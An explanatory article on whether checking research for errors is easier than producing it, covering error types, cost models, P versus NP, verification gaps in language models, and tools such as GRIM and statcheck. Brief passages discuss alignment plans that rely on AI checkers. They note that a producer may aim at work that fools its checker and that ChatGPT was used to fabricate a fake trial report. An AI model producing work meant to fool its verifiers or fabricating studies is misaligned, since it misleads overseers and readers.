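# Is finding errors in research easier than producing research?

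## What is being compared when checking is called easier than producing?

Error detection in research is the search for mistakes in a scientific paper, or in the data, code and proofs behind it. Referees do this before publication and readers do it afterwards, with AI systems now doing a growing share. Many people assume that it takes less effort than the research itself, just as checking a completed crossword takes less effort than solving one. The comparison involves a producer, the person or AI system that carries out and writes up the research, and a checker, the person, program or AI system that looks for errors in it. Machine-learning researchers use the term generation–verification gap for the difference between how well, or with how little effort, an agent can check answers and how well it can produce them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects this idea with the difference between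 recognising a fact and recalling it, and with the distinction in computer science between checking a solution and finding one. It also cites work in which language models were better at generating than at checking.

The assumption matters more now that AI agents write whole papers. In August 2026 the economist Jason Furman built a system in which someone types a topic, often in a single line, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, does the rest, including a simulated peer review. Furman's *AI-Generated Economics Papers* presents five of the results, one of them 65 pages long, and warns that nobody has verified them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes a project that generated 1,000 empirical economics papers between January and April 2026. Skilled labour was too expensive for all of them to be reviewed by hand, so the project used automated checkers. Cowen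 (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes The Economist as reporting that no paper was free of error and 842 had at least one severe error. An AI checker made these judgments, so the accuracy of the count depends on the accuracy of the checker.

Other evidence supports this. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, nine AI agents wrote 135 papers. Six of the nine produced no paper that met all the integrity requirements, while the best, GPT-6-Astra, produced 11 out of 15 that did. The number of papers is also rising. Submissions to arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, grew from roughly 9,900 in September 2016 to 40,400 in September 2026 (Torres, 2026, *No. 028*). In October arXiv limited each submitter to two a month, which sharpened the debate over how to protect the literature from low-quality AI output (Jones, 2026,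 *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*). *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) argues that the labour needed to write a plausible paper used to work as a rough filter, and that AI has removed much of that labour without making papers correspondingly easier to check.

### Finding, confirming, certifying, repairing

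"Checking" covers at least four tasks, and a small invented study shows how much they can differ in effort. A researcher surveys 120 employees of one firm, 60 working from home and 60 in the office. Each person answers four questions on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average of the four answers is that person's job satisfaction score. The paper reports a mean of 7.4 for the home workers, 6.2 for the office workers and 8.6 for everyone together, and concludes that working from home makes people happier in their jobs. The study took 100 hours.

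The overall mean is a typo for 6.8, since the average of two groups cannot be higher than both. The script also has a bug. One question asks how often people think of quitting, so a high answer means low satisfaction and the script should flip the scale, turning a 4 into a 7, but it does this only for the home workers. If the office workers' answers to that question average 4, the bug lowers their satisfaction score by 0.75 points. Their correct mean would then be 6.95, and the difference between the groups would shrink from 1.2 points to 0.45. The comparison is also confounded, because the firm lets only senior staff work from home and senior staff earn more, so seniority or pay could produce the difference on its own.

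| Fault | Finding it | Confirming it once someone has pointed it out | Repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong average | A minute, from the paper alone | Seconds | Minutes |
| Coding bug | Three hours with the script; perhaps impossible without it | Ten minutes: change one line and rerun | Half a day to redo the results and rewrite the text |
| Confounded comparison | Ten minutes for someone who knows the firm; an outsider may never think of it | Days, to find out each person's seniority and reanalyse | Months, for a new study with a better design |

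Finding an error usually means producing an error witness, a short, specific demonstration that a claim is wrong. The witness for the wrong average fits in one line. The witness for the confounded comparison is weaker. Pointing to seniority shows that the data do not establish that working from home makes people happier, but it may still do so.

How easily an alleged error can be confirmed depends heavily on what data and code are available. *A tragedy of errors* (Allison, 2016) recounts 18 months in which Allison and a few colleagues in obesity and nutrition research pursued mistakes in published papers. When the data were online, the group could confirm a suspicion quickly. Some authors sent summaries of their calculations instead of data, and some sent nothing. AI can add to this problem when accusers don't share their own materials. *The future of replications and peer review in the age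 of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous audit of papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. Two AI agents redid the analyses and a third checked the results. The audit's author then posted a list of alleged problems without the data or code needed to check them.

Certifying means establishing that a work contains no serious error, and it has no column in the table because it concerns the study as a whole. A certifier would have to recompute every number, read every line of the script, compare the data file with the questionnaires and rule out rival explanations, with no way to know when every rival explanation had been considered. That could easily take more than the original 100 hours. Even for a fixed list of errors, finding all of them can be much less likely than finding at least one. If a paper contains five errors and a checker catches each with probability one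 half, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, about 97%, while the chance of catching all five is 0.5⁵, about 3%.

Failing to find an error in a claim is weak evidence that the claim is sound. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had one AI model propose results in economic theory and a second try to refute them. The pair caught three of its own false claims, but Koren does not treat a claim as certified just because the second model failed to refute it. It can also be a mistake to treat a claim as unsound because a checker could not certify it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested a program that traces each number in an AI-written paper back to the experiment it supposedly came from, and most of the claims the program could not certify were traceable after all.

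Repair can take the most time and money of the four tasks, even when finding the error took little effort. Allison's group detected most of its errors just by reading papers. It tried to get more than 25 of them corrected and identified at least a dozen more, then gave up because the work took too much time. In one case the group obtained the raw data and submitted a letter to the journal within two weeks, but the journal took 11 months to accept the letter and decide on a retraction. Two other journals asked for fees of $1,716 and about $2,100 to publish a correction of other researchers' mistakes.

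### Kinds of error

The cost of each task also varies with the kind of error, and eight kinds cover most of the ground.

- *Arithmetic*: numbers that cannot be right given the other numbers in the paper, or given the world. Allison's group met p-values above 1, though a p-value is a probability, and adults whose average height had changed by about 7 centimetres in eight weeks.
- *Statistical*: the wrong test, or a misreading of the right one. Researchers may see a significant change in one group and none in another, then announce a difference between the groups without comparing them directly. By Allison's account this can raise the rate of false positives from 5% to as much as 50%.
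- *Mathematical*: a step in a proof or derivation that does not follow.
- *Code*: a program that does something other than what the paper describes, like the half-applied flip in the survey.
- *Citation*: a source that does not support the sentence citing it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark built on real papers, grades these from subtle, such as a missing qualifier, to blatant, such as a conclusion turned back to front.
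- *Conceptual*: a fault in what a study measures, assumes or infers, as opposed to a slip in carrying it out. Confounding belongs here. So does the paper that started Allison's project, which estimated the effect of fast food on children's weight with a model that overstated effects more than tenfold.
- *Omission*: something missing from the paper, such as any mention of seniority, or of respondents whom the researcher dropped.
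- *False finding honestly reported*: nobody slipped, and the claim is still untrue. At the usual threshold, about one test in twenty of an effect that does not exist comes out significant by chance, and the significant results are the ones that tend to reach print.

The boundaries between the eight categories are loose. *Beyond fabrication* found that unsupported numbers in agents' papers were mostly real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Such a mismatch could count as a code error or a writing mistake, depending on how it happened. Not everyone would call all eight "errors", either. *Improving open and rigorous science* adopts a definition that requires an action or conclusion to be "demonstrably and unequivocally incorrect". The wrong average meets that definition. A contested assumption may not, and an honest false finding involves no incorrect action, though it misleads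 a reader who relies on it just as badly.

Two standard ways of testing a published result cover different parts of this list. Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data to see whether it gives the reported results. Replication means collecting new data to see whether the finding holds, although some projects also count existing data that the original study did not use. In the survey, reproduction would expose the 8.6 as an error but produce the 6.2 again, because the code would still contain the bug. Replication with a new script would remove the bug. But if the new firm also reserved home working for senior staff, the confounded difference would reappear and look like a successful replication.

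Checking and producing research are both hard to do at scale. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises a programme in which 865 researchers tested claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. The researchers tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers and succeeded precisely for 54% and at least approximately for 74%. The rate of precise success was 77% when the original authors had shared both data and code, but 11% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Some of that difference must reflect the difficulty of rebuilding a dataset, so a failed reproduction does not necessarily mean the paper contains a mistake.

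The same caution applies to replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 164 papers, about half of which succeeded. The typical test was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected an effect of the size originally reported. Even so, the paper lists several ways a replication can fail when the original was credible, including a false negative, a poor design, and a difference between the two studies that seemed unimportant beforehand.

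### Scoring a checker and adding up the bill

Recall and precision measure how well a checker performs. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that point to real errors; the rest are false alarms. A checker that flags every sentence has perfect recall but very low precision.

Measuring recall requires knowing which errors a paper contains. One solution is for researchers to plant the errors. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach, building 713 pairs of papers and errors, with each error chosen to undermine a key claim. Planted errors are plentiful and come with an answer key, but they may not resemble the mistakes researchers make. The alternative is to use natural errors, which were made by the papers' original authors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, the project page of a benchmark called SPOT, describes a collection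 of natural errors that the original authors have confirmed. An answer key for natural errors contains only those that somebody has already noticed. SPOT counts any alarm that does not match its key as false, so finding a real but previously unknown mistake would lower a checker's precision.

A simple cost account needs a few more quantities. Let *P* be the cost of producing the paper, *C* the cost of one checking pass, *A* the number of alarms the pass raises, *V* the cost of confirming or dismissing each alarm, and *q* the precision. One pass then yields *q* × *A* confirmed errors, assuming that no two alarms concern the same error and that confirmation is reliable. So:

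cost per confirmed error = (*C* + *A* × *V*) / (*q* × *A*) = *C* / (*q* × *A*) + *V* / *q*

Suppose an AI pass costs $5 and flags 20 possible errors, an expert spends $15 worth of time checking each one, and a quarter of them are real. The five confirmed errors cost $305 in total, or $61 each. Making the AI free would only reduce that to $60 per error. Doubling its precision, so that it found the same five errors with ten flags, would reduce it to $31.

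In practice, checking can raise a large number of alarms. The Economist report that Cowen quotes also covers a test by Refine, a research-verification firm, on 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals. Several AI models and a human reviewer flagged 4,158 issues, but only one paper in ten contained a grave error. Spending 15 minutes on each issue would take about 1,040 hours.

The $61 is not directly comparable to *P*, because *P* is the cost of producing a whole paper and $61 is the cost of finding one error in it. For a reader deciding whether to discard the paper, one fatal error may be enough. A reader who wants to build on it needs something closer to certification, and the formula leaves out the errors that the pass missed. Ma adds that the producer does the work once, but every reader who wants assurance has to check it again. If 50 readers each spend four hours checking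 the 100-hour survey, they spend 200 hours in total, twice the time it took to produce.

The answer can also depend on whether the comparison is of money, working hours, elapsed time or expertise. A checking pass by an AI may cost very little compared with a researcher's salary, but the expert who reviews the possible errors it flags may account for most of the working hours. Replicating a ten-year follow-up study takes ten years however many people work on it, while Allison's 11-month wait took few hours of anyone's work. Payment can bring in more checkers, as with ERROR, a programme that pays reviewers to examine published papers. According to Dementia Researcher's *cash for catching scientific errors*, ERROR pays bonuses of up to 2,500 Swiss francs for the most serious errors, and authors receive 250 francs for answering questions and making data available. Expertise is harder to buy.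 The Economist report cites an experiment in economic theory by Alexis Akira Toda, who found that AI makes a candidate flaw easier to check but "does not yet reliably substitute for the human judgment" that locates it.

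## Is there a general reason to expect checking to be easier?

The best-known argument for expecting checking to be easier comes from computer science. Since 1971 researchers have asked whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve, a question called P versus NP. Most of them expect the answer to be no, but nobody had proved it as of late November 2026 (Maier, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, 2026). *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but seconds to check. A finished grid is correct if each of its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit once, so checking it takes 27 short inspections. A puzzle with 51 blank cells can be filled in about 5 × 10⁴⁸ ways. Good methods skip nearly all of these, but nobody knows a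 method that stays fast for every puzzle as the grid gets larger.

"Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer this fast. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a program can check this fast. A completed grid, for example, is a certificate for the question "Does this puzzle have a solution?" Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. If P and NP differ, no program can answer some of the questions in NP fast, and for those questions checking a certificate is easier than finding one.

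Solutions to NP problems can be checked quickly because computer scientists define the class that way. The argument from NP therefore gives no reason to think that a problem outside the class, such as whether a diet is good for people, will be easy to check.

Recent results make it look more likely that P and NP differ, but less certain by how much. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Researchers had considered this problem a warm-up since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In October, however, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis (*Computational Complexity*, 2026). The hypothesis implied that the time needed to solve certain NP problems grows exponentially in the worst case. Since it is false, the gap between solving and checking may be smaller than many computer scientists had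 assumed. These results also concern only the worst case as problems grow, and everyday problems may be much easier. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances already bring most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, without breaking cryptographic codes.

### Showing that an error exists, and showing that none does

A question that has a short certificate when the answer is "yes" may not have one when the answer is "no". A completed grid shows that a Sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every Sudoku that has no solution. Similarly, there may be a short certificate that a paper contains an error, like the one for the survey's impossible average, even if there is none for a paper that is free of errors.

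*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this asymmetry to test language models on mathematics that humans may not fully understand. One model writes a question and another answers it. The first can then allege a specific error, which it must support with a witness that a judge can assess from a short excerpt. Other models vote on the allegation, and a human decides when they disagree. Confirming that an entire 50-page proof is valid may be infeasible, but a human can often tell whether one step follows from the previous one. The rankings of the eight models stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges, which suggests that confirming an error can take less ability than finding it. Marro and colleagues do not treat an answer that survives this process as proven correct, and they warn that some fields lack short witnesses.

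Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, relies on the same asymmetry in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Leike argues that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but can much more easily decide whether a possible bug is real if a second AI model points to it.

This is an argument that errors are easy to *confirm*. It leaves open whether *finding* them is easier than doing the research. A checker looking for a witness and a researcher looking for a result are both like someone facing an empty Sudoku grid. P versus NP does not determine which search takes longer, and a paper written in a week could contain an error that takes a month to find.

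### Wentworth's objection and the second attempt

Some plans for AI safety assume a much broader asymmetry. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* calls "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle and applies it to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. John Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes this, arguing that the intuition comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition.

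In Wentworth's counterexample, writing a computer program that halts is trivial, since it can print one word and stop, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. A commenter adds the more practical case of multiplying two large primes. A computer can do this in almost no time, but someone who sees only the product may have to factor it to verify that it has exactly two prime factors.

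In both cases checking becomes easier if the producer has to supply evidence. Whoever multiplied the primes can supply them, and the checker can then confirm the claim quickly. Several commenters point out that a producer can likewise submit a program with a proof that it halts. One of them adds that checking need never be harder than solving if the producer has a valid method for answering the question, because the checker can run that method again. In research, this means redoing the study, so checking takes at most roughly as much work as the original research. But this applies only if the original method could establish the claim, which the confounded survey could not.

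Another reply in the comments argues from everyday cases, such as reviewing a paper, which takes less effort than writing one. It compares Wentworth's example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches requires precise instruments and a definition of "tall". The person who asked needs neither, because they can reject a borderline pile and ask for a taller one. A checker who can demand another attempt needs to recognise only *some* good work, and can reject anything too hard to judge.

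A commenter defending Wentworth's position answers that a producer may be looking for work that fools the checker. The commenter adds that reviewing looks easy only because nobody expects referees to catch every problem, and that if missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The reply is that if *making* an error carried a death sentence, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. This is a fair point about standards. Producing a paper that happens to be right can take little work, but producing one and *knowing* that it is right also requires verifying it. Comparing a producer who skips that step with a checker who has to do it will make producing look easier.

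The survey of home working shows what each side gets right. To accept its conclusion that home working makes people happier in their jobs, a journal editor would have to rule out every other difference between the groups as the cause, and no short certificate can do that. This supports Wentworth. But the editor can return the paper and ask for a trial in which the firm draws lots to decide who works from home. Seniority and pay would then differ between the groups only by chance, and the editor could check the record of the draw instead of an open-ended list of rival explanations. Checking would be easier, but the producer would have to do many more months of work. Some firms would refuse to run the trial, and the editor might then have to reject a true conclusion.

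Another attempt also does not help with an error that the editor does not suspect. The half-applied flip in the script could recur in the new trial even if the record of the draw is correct. Each resubmission also gives a bad paper another chance to be accepted. If an editor wrongly accepts 5% of flawed papers and the decisions are independent, a producer who submits 20 flawed papers has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one accepted.

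People who draw on everyday experience also disagree about how long it takes to judge a paper. *Note on something from the superalignment section* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes that a paper takes months or years to write but only a couple of hours to judge, though catching fraud may take longer. The note's author replies that a couple of hours is enough for only some papers. Both could be right if Aschenbrenner means recognising a weak paper and the note's author means confirming that a strong-looking one is sound.

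In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, the view that verifying solutions is generally easy, which he says would make delegation viable in a deep and general way. "Easy" is a stronger claim than "easier than production". Checking a refrigerator is hard because it may have flaws that its buyer will never notice, but building a better one from scratch would be harder still. The weaker claim may not be enough to justify handing research to an AI, because checking could take half as long as the research and still be too slow to keep up with a thousand papers.

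### When is a task easy to check?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that whether checking is easier than producing depends on the task. Checking a website is much easier than building it, since engineers may spend years on a site that any visitor can try out. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei's example from science is a new diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test on a general population.

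According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable for *training* an AI system. They are stricter than a human reader needs, since a referee, for example, doesn't need a verdict within seconds. The table applies them to two claims in the survey.

| Wei's condition | The average satisfaction of home workers is 7.4 | Home working makes people happier in their jobs |
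|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Yes, once the scoring rule is fixed | Only partly: researchers may dispute the questions asked or the comparison made |
| A check takes seconds | Yes, with the data and script | No: a new study could take months |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | Rarely: each new study needs its own participants |
| The result of the check closely tracks quality | Only for the calculation: a rerun repeats any bug in the script | Weakly: a replication can fail or succeed for reasons unrelated to the claim |
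| Solutions can be ranked by how good they are | Yes, by distance from the recomputed average | With difficulty: a larger sample and a better comparison may point to different winners |

Research thus meets most of the conditions when a claim reduces to a calculation on available data, but few of them when the claim is about the world. The problems Wei considers ideal are ones that reduce to calculation. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and tests solutions automatically, worked on puzzles such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones, where a program can measure every attempt. If Wei is right about training, AI systems that produce research will improve fastest at the parts that are easiest to check.

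Wei also argues that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes grading a mathematics competition trivial, and a good set of tests can replace a slow reading of someone's code. In the survey, a checker could make up an office worker who answers 8 to three questions and 3 to the question about quitting. The correct score is 8, since the script should turn the 3 into an 8, but the faulty script would return 6.75. Running this test takes seconds, but thinking of it takes longer and requires the checker to know what the script should do. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes the general point that applying a specification is judgment, while writing one is generation. Part of the work of checking is therefore deciding what would count as correct.

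### Measuring the gap in language models

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because the same model can answer a question and then judge answers to it. Yuda Song and co-authors gave the generation–verification gap a formal definition in *Mind the Gap* (2025). Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of the answers from a model *f*. The model then scores its own answers, and a filter keeps the ones with good scores or gives them more weight. If *J*(*f*′) is the average quality after filtering, then:

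gap = *J*(*f*′) − *J*(*f*)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. It then accepts 36 of its 40 right answers and 12 of its 60 wrong ones. Of the 48 answers it keeps, 75% are right, compared with 40% of the original 100, so the gap is 35 percentage points.

For a model that checks itself, *The Future of Facts* instead measures the share of its own answers that the model judges correctly, minus the share that it gets right. The model in the example judges 84 answers correctly (36 rightly accepted and 48 rightly rejected), which gives a gap of 44 points. This measure can make a useless checker look good. A model that gets 10 answers out of 100 right and calls all 100 wrong has judged 90 of them correctly, a gap of 80 points, although its verdicts are no help in choosing between answers. When users supply the claims to check, *The Future of Facts* corrects for this by subtracting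 the score of a checker that always gives the more common verdict.

The paper's main experiments trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, that could not have been in their earlier training. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. This gap generally closed with more training, though one small model kept it throughout. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. The gap therefore depended on how much the models had trained on a fact, and how recently.

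When a fact was updated, the models became worse at checking answers than at producing them. After training on sentences with a new answer, they produced that answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to check, they accepted both. This is probably because the training sentences never included a statement that the old answer was now wrong. An AI checker with the same weakness could approve a paper that relies on an overturned finding, even though it would give the newer finding if asked directly.

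GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, two commercial models that newer ones have since overtaken, showed similar patterns. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If two people disagreed about a score and one of them was right, the model would accept only the correct score in about 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest. For stock market closing prices, which are much better documented, the models could also produce the answers, so the gap between checking and producing largely closed. Where the gap remained, more reasoning did not close it.

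These results are about recalling single facts, which resembles checking a citation more than checking a research design. *The Future of Facts* puts computational gaps in a separate category, as it does aesthetic ones, such as recognising great prose without being able to write it. For chains of reasoning, *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that checking should be easier for a model because it only has to test whether a given chain connects the premises to the conclusion, whereas producing requires finding such a chain. Whether models verify proofs better than they write them is a separate empirical question.

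*Judging Is Not Enumerating* generally finds support for an advantage in checking, but it discusses an earlier programming study that reported the reverse. In that study, language models were better at writing test oracles, the parts of a software test that specify the correct output, than at determining which existing oracles were correct. This may be because a model can choose to write an oracle it understands, but has to judge whatever someone else wrote, including borderline cases.

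### A limit on every checker

No checker, however capable, can separate valid from invalid work if the two look the same. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) makes this precise using Le Cam's method, a classical result in statistics. Let *P*₊ be the distribution of what a checker sees when a paper is valid, and *P*₋ the distribution when it is invalid. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of papers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

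Any checker that gives a yes-or-no verdict divides the possible papers into those it flags and those it passes. The set it flags cannot differ in probability by more than TV, so:

share of invalid papers flagged − share of valid papers flagged ≤ TV

If half of all papers are valid, a checker's accuracy can be at most (1 + TV) / 2. Suppose that 30% of invalid papers contain an inconsistency that never appears in valid ones, and that the rest are indistinguishable from valid papers. TV is then 0.3, and no checker can be right more than 65% of the time on average, because it can catch the papers with the inconsistency but can only guess about the others.

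A faster computer or a more intelligent model would not raise this limit, but more evidence could. The survey's coding bug may be invisible in the paper but obvious in the script, so access to the script increases the distance between the two distributions. When a mathematical proof is written out in full, the text determines whether it is valid, so the distributions do not overlap and the obstacle is the work of reading it. A false finding from an honest study is at the opposite extreme, because chance can produce the same data as a real effect. As Gutiérrez notes, the result limits how well anyone can check research but does not establish whether producing it is harder or easier than checking it.

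Adding more checkers runs into a related limit when they share a blind spot. Let *α* be the share of claims that are invalid, *c* the share of those that no checker of a given kind can detect, and *s* the chance that one checker detects any of the others. If *m* checkers work independently and someone corrects or removes every invalid claim they flag, the share of claims that are invalid afterwards is:

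*α* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *s*)^*m*]

With *α* = 20%, *c* = 25% and *s* = 50%, one checker reduces the share of invalid claims from 20% to 12.5%, and three reduce it to about 6.9%. No number of similar checkers can bring it below 5%. Using models from different companies may not remove the blind spot either. In *The Future of Facts*, the GPT and Gemini models were each more than 90% accurate on stock market data, but they failed on the same items more than twice as often as expected by chance. Gutiérrez recommends adding something different in kind, such as new evidence, human expertise or a formal check.

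## Which numerical and statistical errors can be caught from the paper alone?

Many checkers have only the published paper to work with, but some of the numbers in it constrain others. For example, an average has to be one that the stated number of people could produce, and a p-value has to match the result of its statistical test. Several quick tests rely on constraints like these, and a checker can run them without understanding the research.

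### Impossible averages

The GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") checks whether a mean is arithmetically possible. It works for whole-number data, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The sum of such answers is a whole number, so the mean of *n* answers must be a whole number divided by *n*.

Suppose a paper reports that 28 people gave whole-number answers with a mean of 5.19. Since 28 × 5.19 = 145.32, the answers would have to add up to 145 or 146. But 145/28 is 5.179, which rounds to 5.18, and 146/28 is 5.214, which rounds to 5.21, so the reported mean is impossible. A reader can prove the error with these two divisions in under a minute.

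The mismatch between the mean of 5.19 and the sample size of 28 doesn't show which number is wrong. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the mean could be 140/27, which rounds to 5.19. The paper's only fault would then be not reporting the missing answer.

GRIM becomes less useful as the sample grows. Possible means are 1/*n* apart, and a mean reported to two decimal places can take 100 values between consecutive whole numbers. With 28 answers, 28 of those 100 values are possible, so the test would catch about 72% of random errors in the decimals. With 80 answers it would catch about 20%, and with 100 or more it would catch none. Finer scales have the same effect. If researchers weigh 28 people to the nearest 0.1 kg, the possible means are less than 0.004 kg apart, so every two-decimal mean is possible. GRIM would also be useless for the survey of home working, which reports means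 of 240 answers to one decimal place.

The developers of the GRIM test looked at 260 recent psychology articles and could apply the test to only 71. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean. The developers requested the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error. Authors who share their data may not be typical, but the results suggest that GRIM raises few false alarms.

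An extension called GRIMMER also tests the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread. Suppose the paper corrects its mean to 5.18, so that the 28 answers add up to 145, and gives a standard deviation of 1.20. Under the usual formula for a sample, the squares of the answers must then add up to 790, the only whole number that fits. But if whole numbers have an odd total, their squares do too. Since 145 is odd and 790 is even, a standard deviation of 1.20 is impossible. Polytechnique Insights' *Research how to spot errors in medical publications* describes a newer tool, GRIM-U, which checks for inconsistencies in the Mann–Whitney U test, a way of comparing two groups of patients.

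### Recomputing p-values

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. Psychology papers tend to print the p-value next to a test statistic and its degrees of freedom. The test statistic measures how far the data depart from what we would expect if there were no effect, and the degrees of freedom usually depend on the sample size. Together they determine the p-value, so anyone can recompute it without the data.

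*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes statcheck, a free program that checks p-values automatically. It converts an article to plain text, searches for results in the style of the American Psychological Association (APA), recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. It allows for rounding, so it accepts the result "*t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05". A *t* of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, but the printed 2.0 may be 2.05 rounded down, and 2.05 gives .0498.

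An inconsistency is "gross" if it changes whether the result is significant. One example is "*F*(2, 56) = 1.203, *p* < .001", because that *F* gives a p-value of about .31. The *F* may be a typo for 12.03, in which case the reported p-value is correct. *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, the program's manual, warns that statcheck only detects whether a set of numbers is consistent.

Nuijten and her co-authors ran statcheck on 30,717 articles that eight psychology journals published between 1985 and 2013. It extracted 258,105 results from 16,695 of them. Of these articles, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% contained a gross inconsistency. The rates for individual results were much lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%, because an article with many results has many chances to include an error. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results that authors called significant (1.56%)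 than among the rest (0.97%). Researchers may round p-values down on purpose or be less likely to double-check a result they hoped for.

These figures depend on the accuracy of statcheck, which Schmidt (2016) disputes in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*. Researchers who run many tests, or whose data violate a test's assumptions, often correct the p-value upwards but print the original test statistic and degrees of freedom. Statcheck then wrongly flags an error because the numbers don't match. In one of Schmidt's own papers, it extracted 86 of 98 results and flagged 18, only four of which were real mistakes. Statcheck also fails to flag results that lack a necessary correction, because their numbers match.

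Nuijten and her co-authors acknowledged this problem but thought it was rare, because only 0.3% of their articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction. Schmidt found the word in 7.6% of a personal collection of about 800 papers, which was not a representative sample either.

The two sides also summarise statcheck's performance differently. Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, gives an overall accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%. Schmidt calculates a precision of 60% and a recall of 52% from data in the developers' own study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies*. These figures can both be true, because the statcheck website applies the accuracy figure only to results that the program extracts, and it failed to recognise 435 of the 1,120 tests in Schmidt's calculation. Only about 5% of the tests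 were inconsistent, so a program that flagged no errors would still have been about 95% accurate.

Statcheck's low recall is mainly due to how results are formatted. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the program on 187 short strings of invented results. It missed a result if a semicolon replaced a comma, or if an effect size appeared between the test statistic and the p-value. Böschen thinks language models could handle more formats but could not replace a knowledgeable reader.

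The program became controversial when its results were published. R-bloggers' *Statcheck* reports that the project posted automated reports on 50,000 papers to PubPeer, a site for comments on published research. It also reports that a former president of the Association for Psychological Science called this "methodological terrorism". The German Psychological Society demanded that all incorrect entries be deleted, but Schmidt writes that even demonstrably wrong ones remained.

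Running statcheck before publication has caused less trouble, because authors can explain or fix a mismatch. The publisher PsychOpen has run it on every accepted research article since 2017. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared more than 7,000 articles from two journals that adopted statcheck during peer review and two similar journals that did not. Adoption was associated with a steep decline in inconsistencies. The journals were not chosen at random, so other changes in editorial policy may have contributed.

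### Wrong results with consistent numbers

A paper can pass all these checks and still be badly wrong. If researchers measure the same 60 people before and after a treatment but analyse them as two separate groups, they have used the wrong test, but the program will find no error as long as they calculated it correctly. The coding bug in the survey of home working would also pass, because 6.2 is the correct average of the miscoded answers.

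Selective reporting also leaves the printed numbers consistent with one another. Suppose a treatment does nothing and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one comes out significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they publish only that one, its p-value will match its test statistic, and the problem lies in the nine results the paper leaves out. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley (2024) found signs of both selective reporting and p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result is significant) in clinical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*.

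Invented data can also be consistent. If a forger makes up a spreadsheet and calculates every mean and p-value from it, the results will pass GRIM and statcheck because they are the correct statistics for the invented data. AI also makes it easier to write up a fake study. Fossler (2026) describes how researchers used simple ChatGPT prompts to create an article about a randomised trial that never took place.

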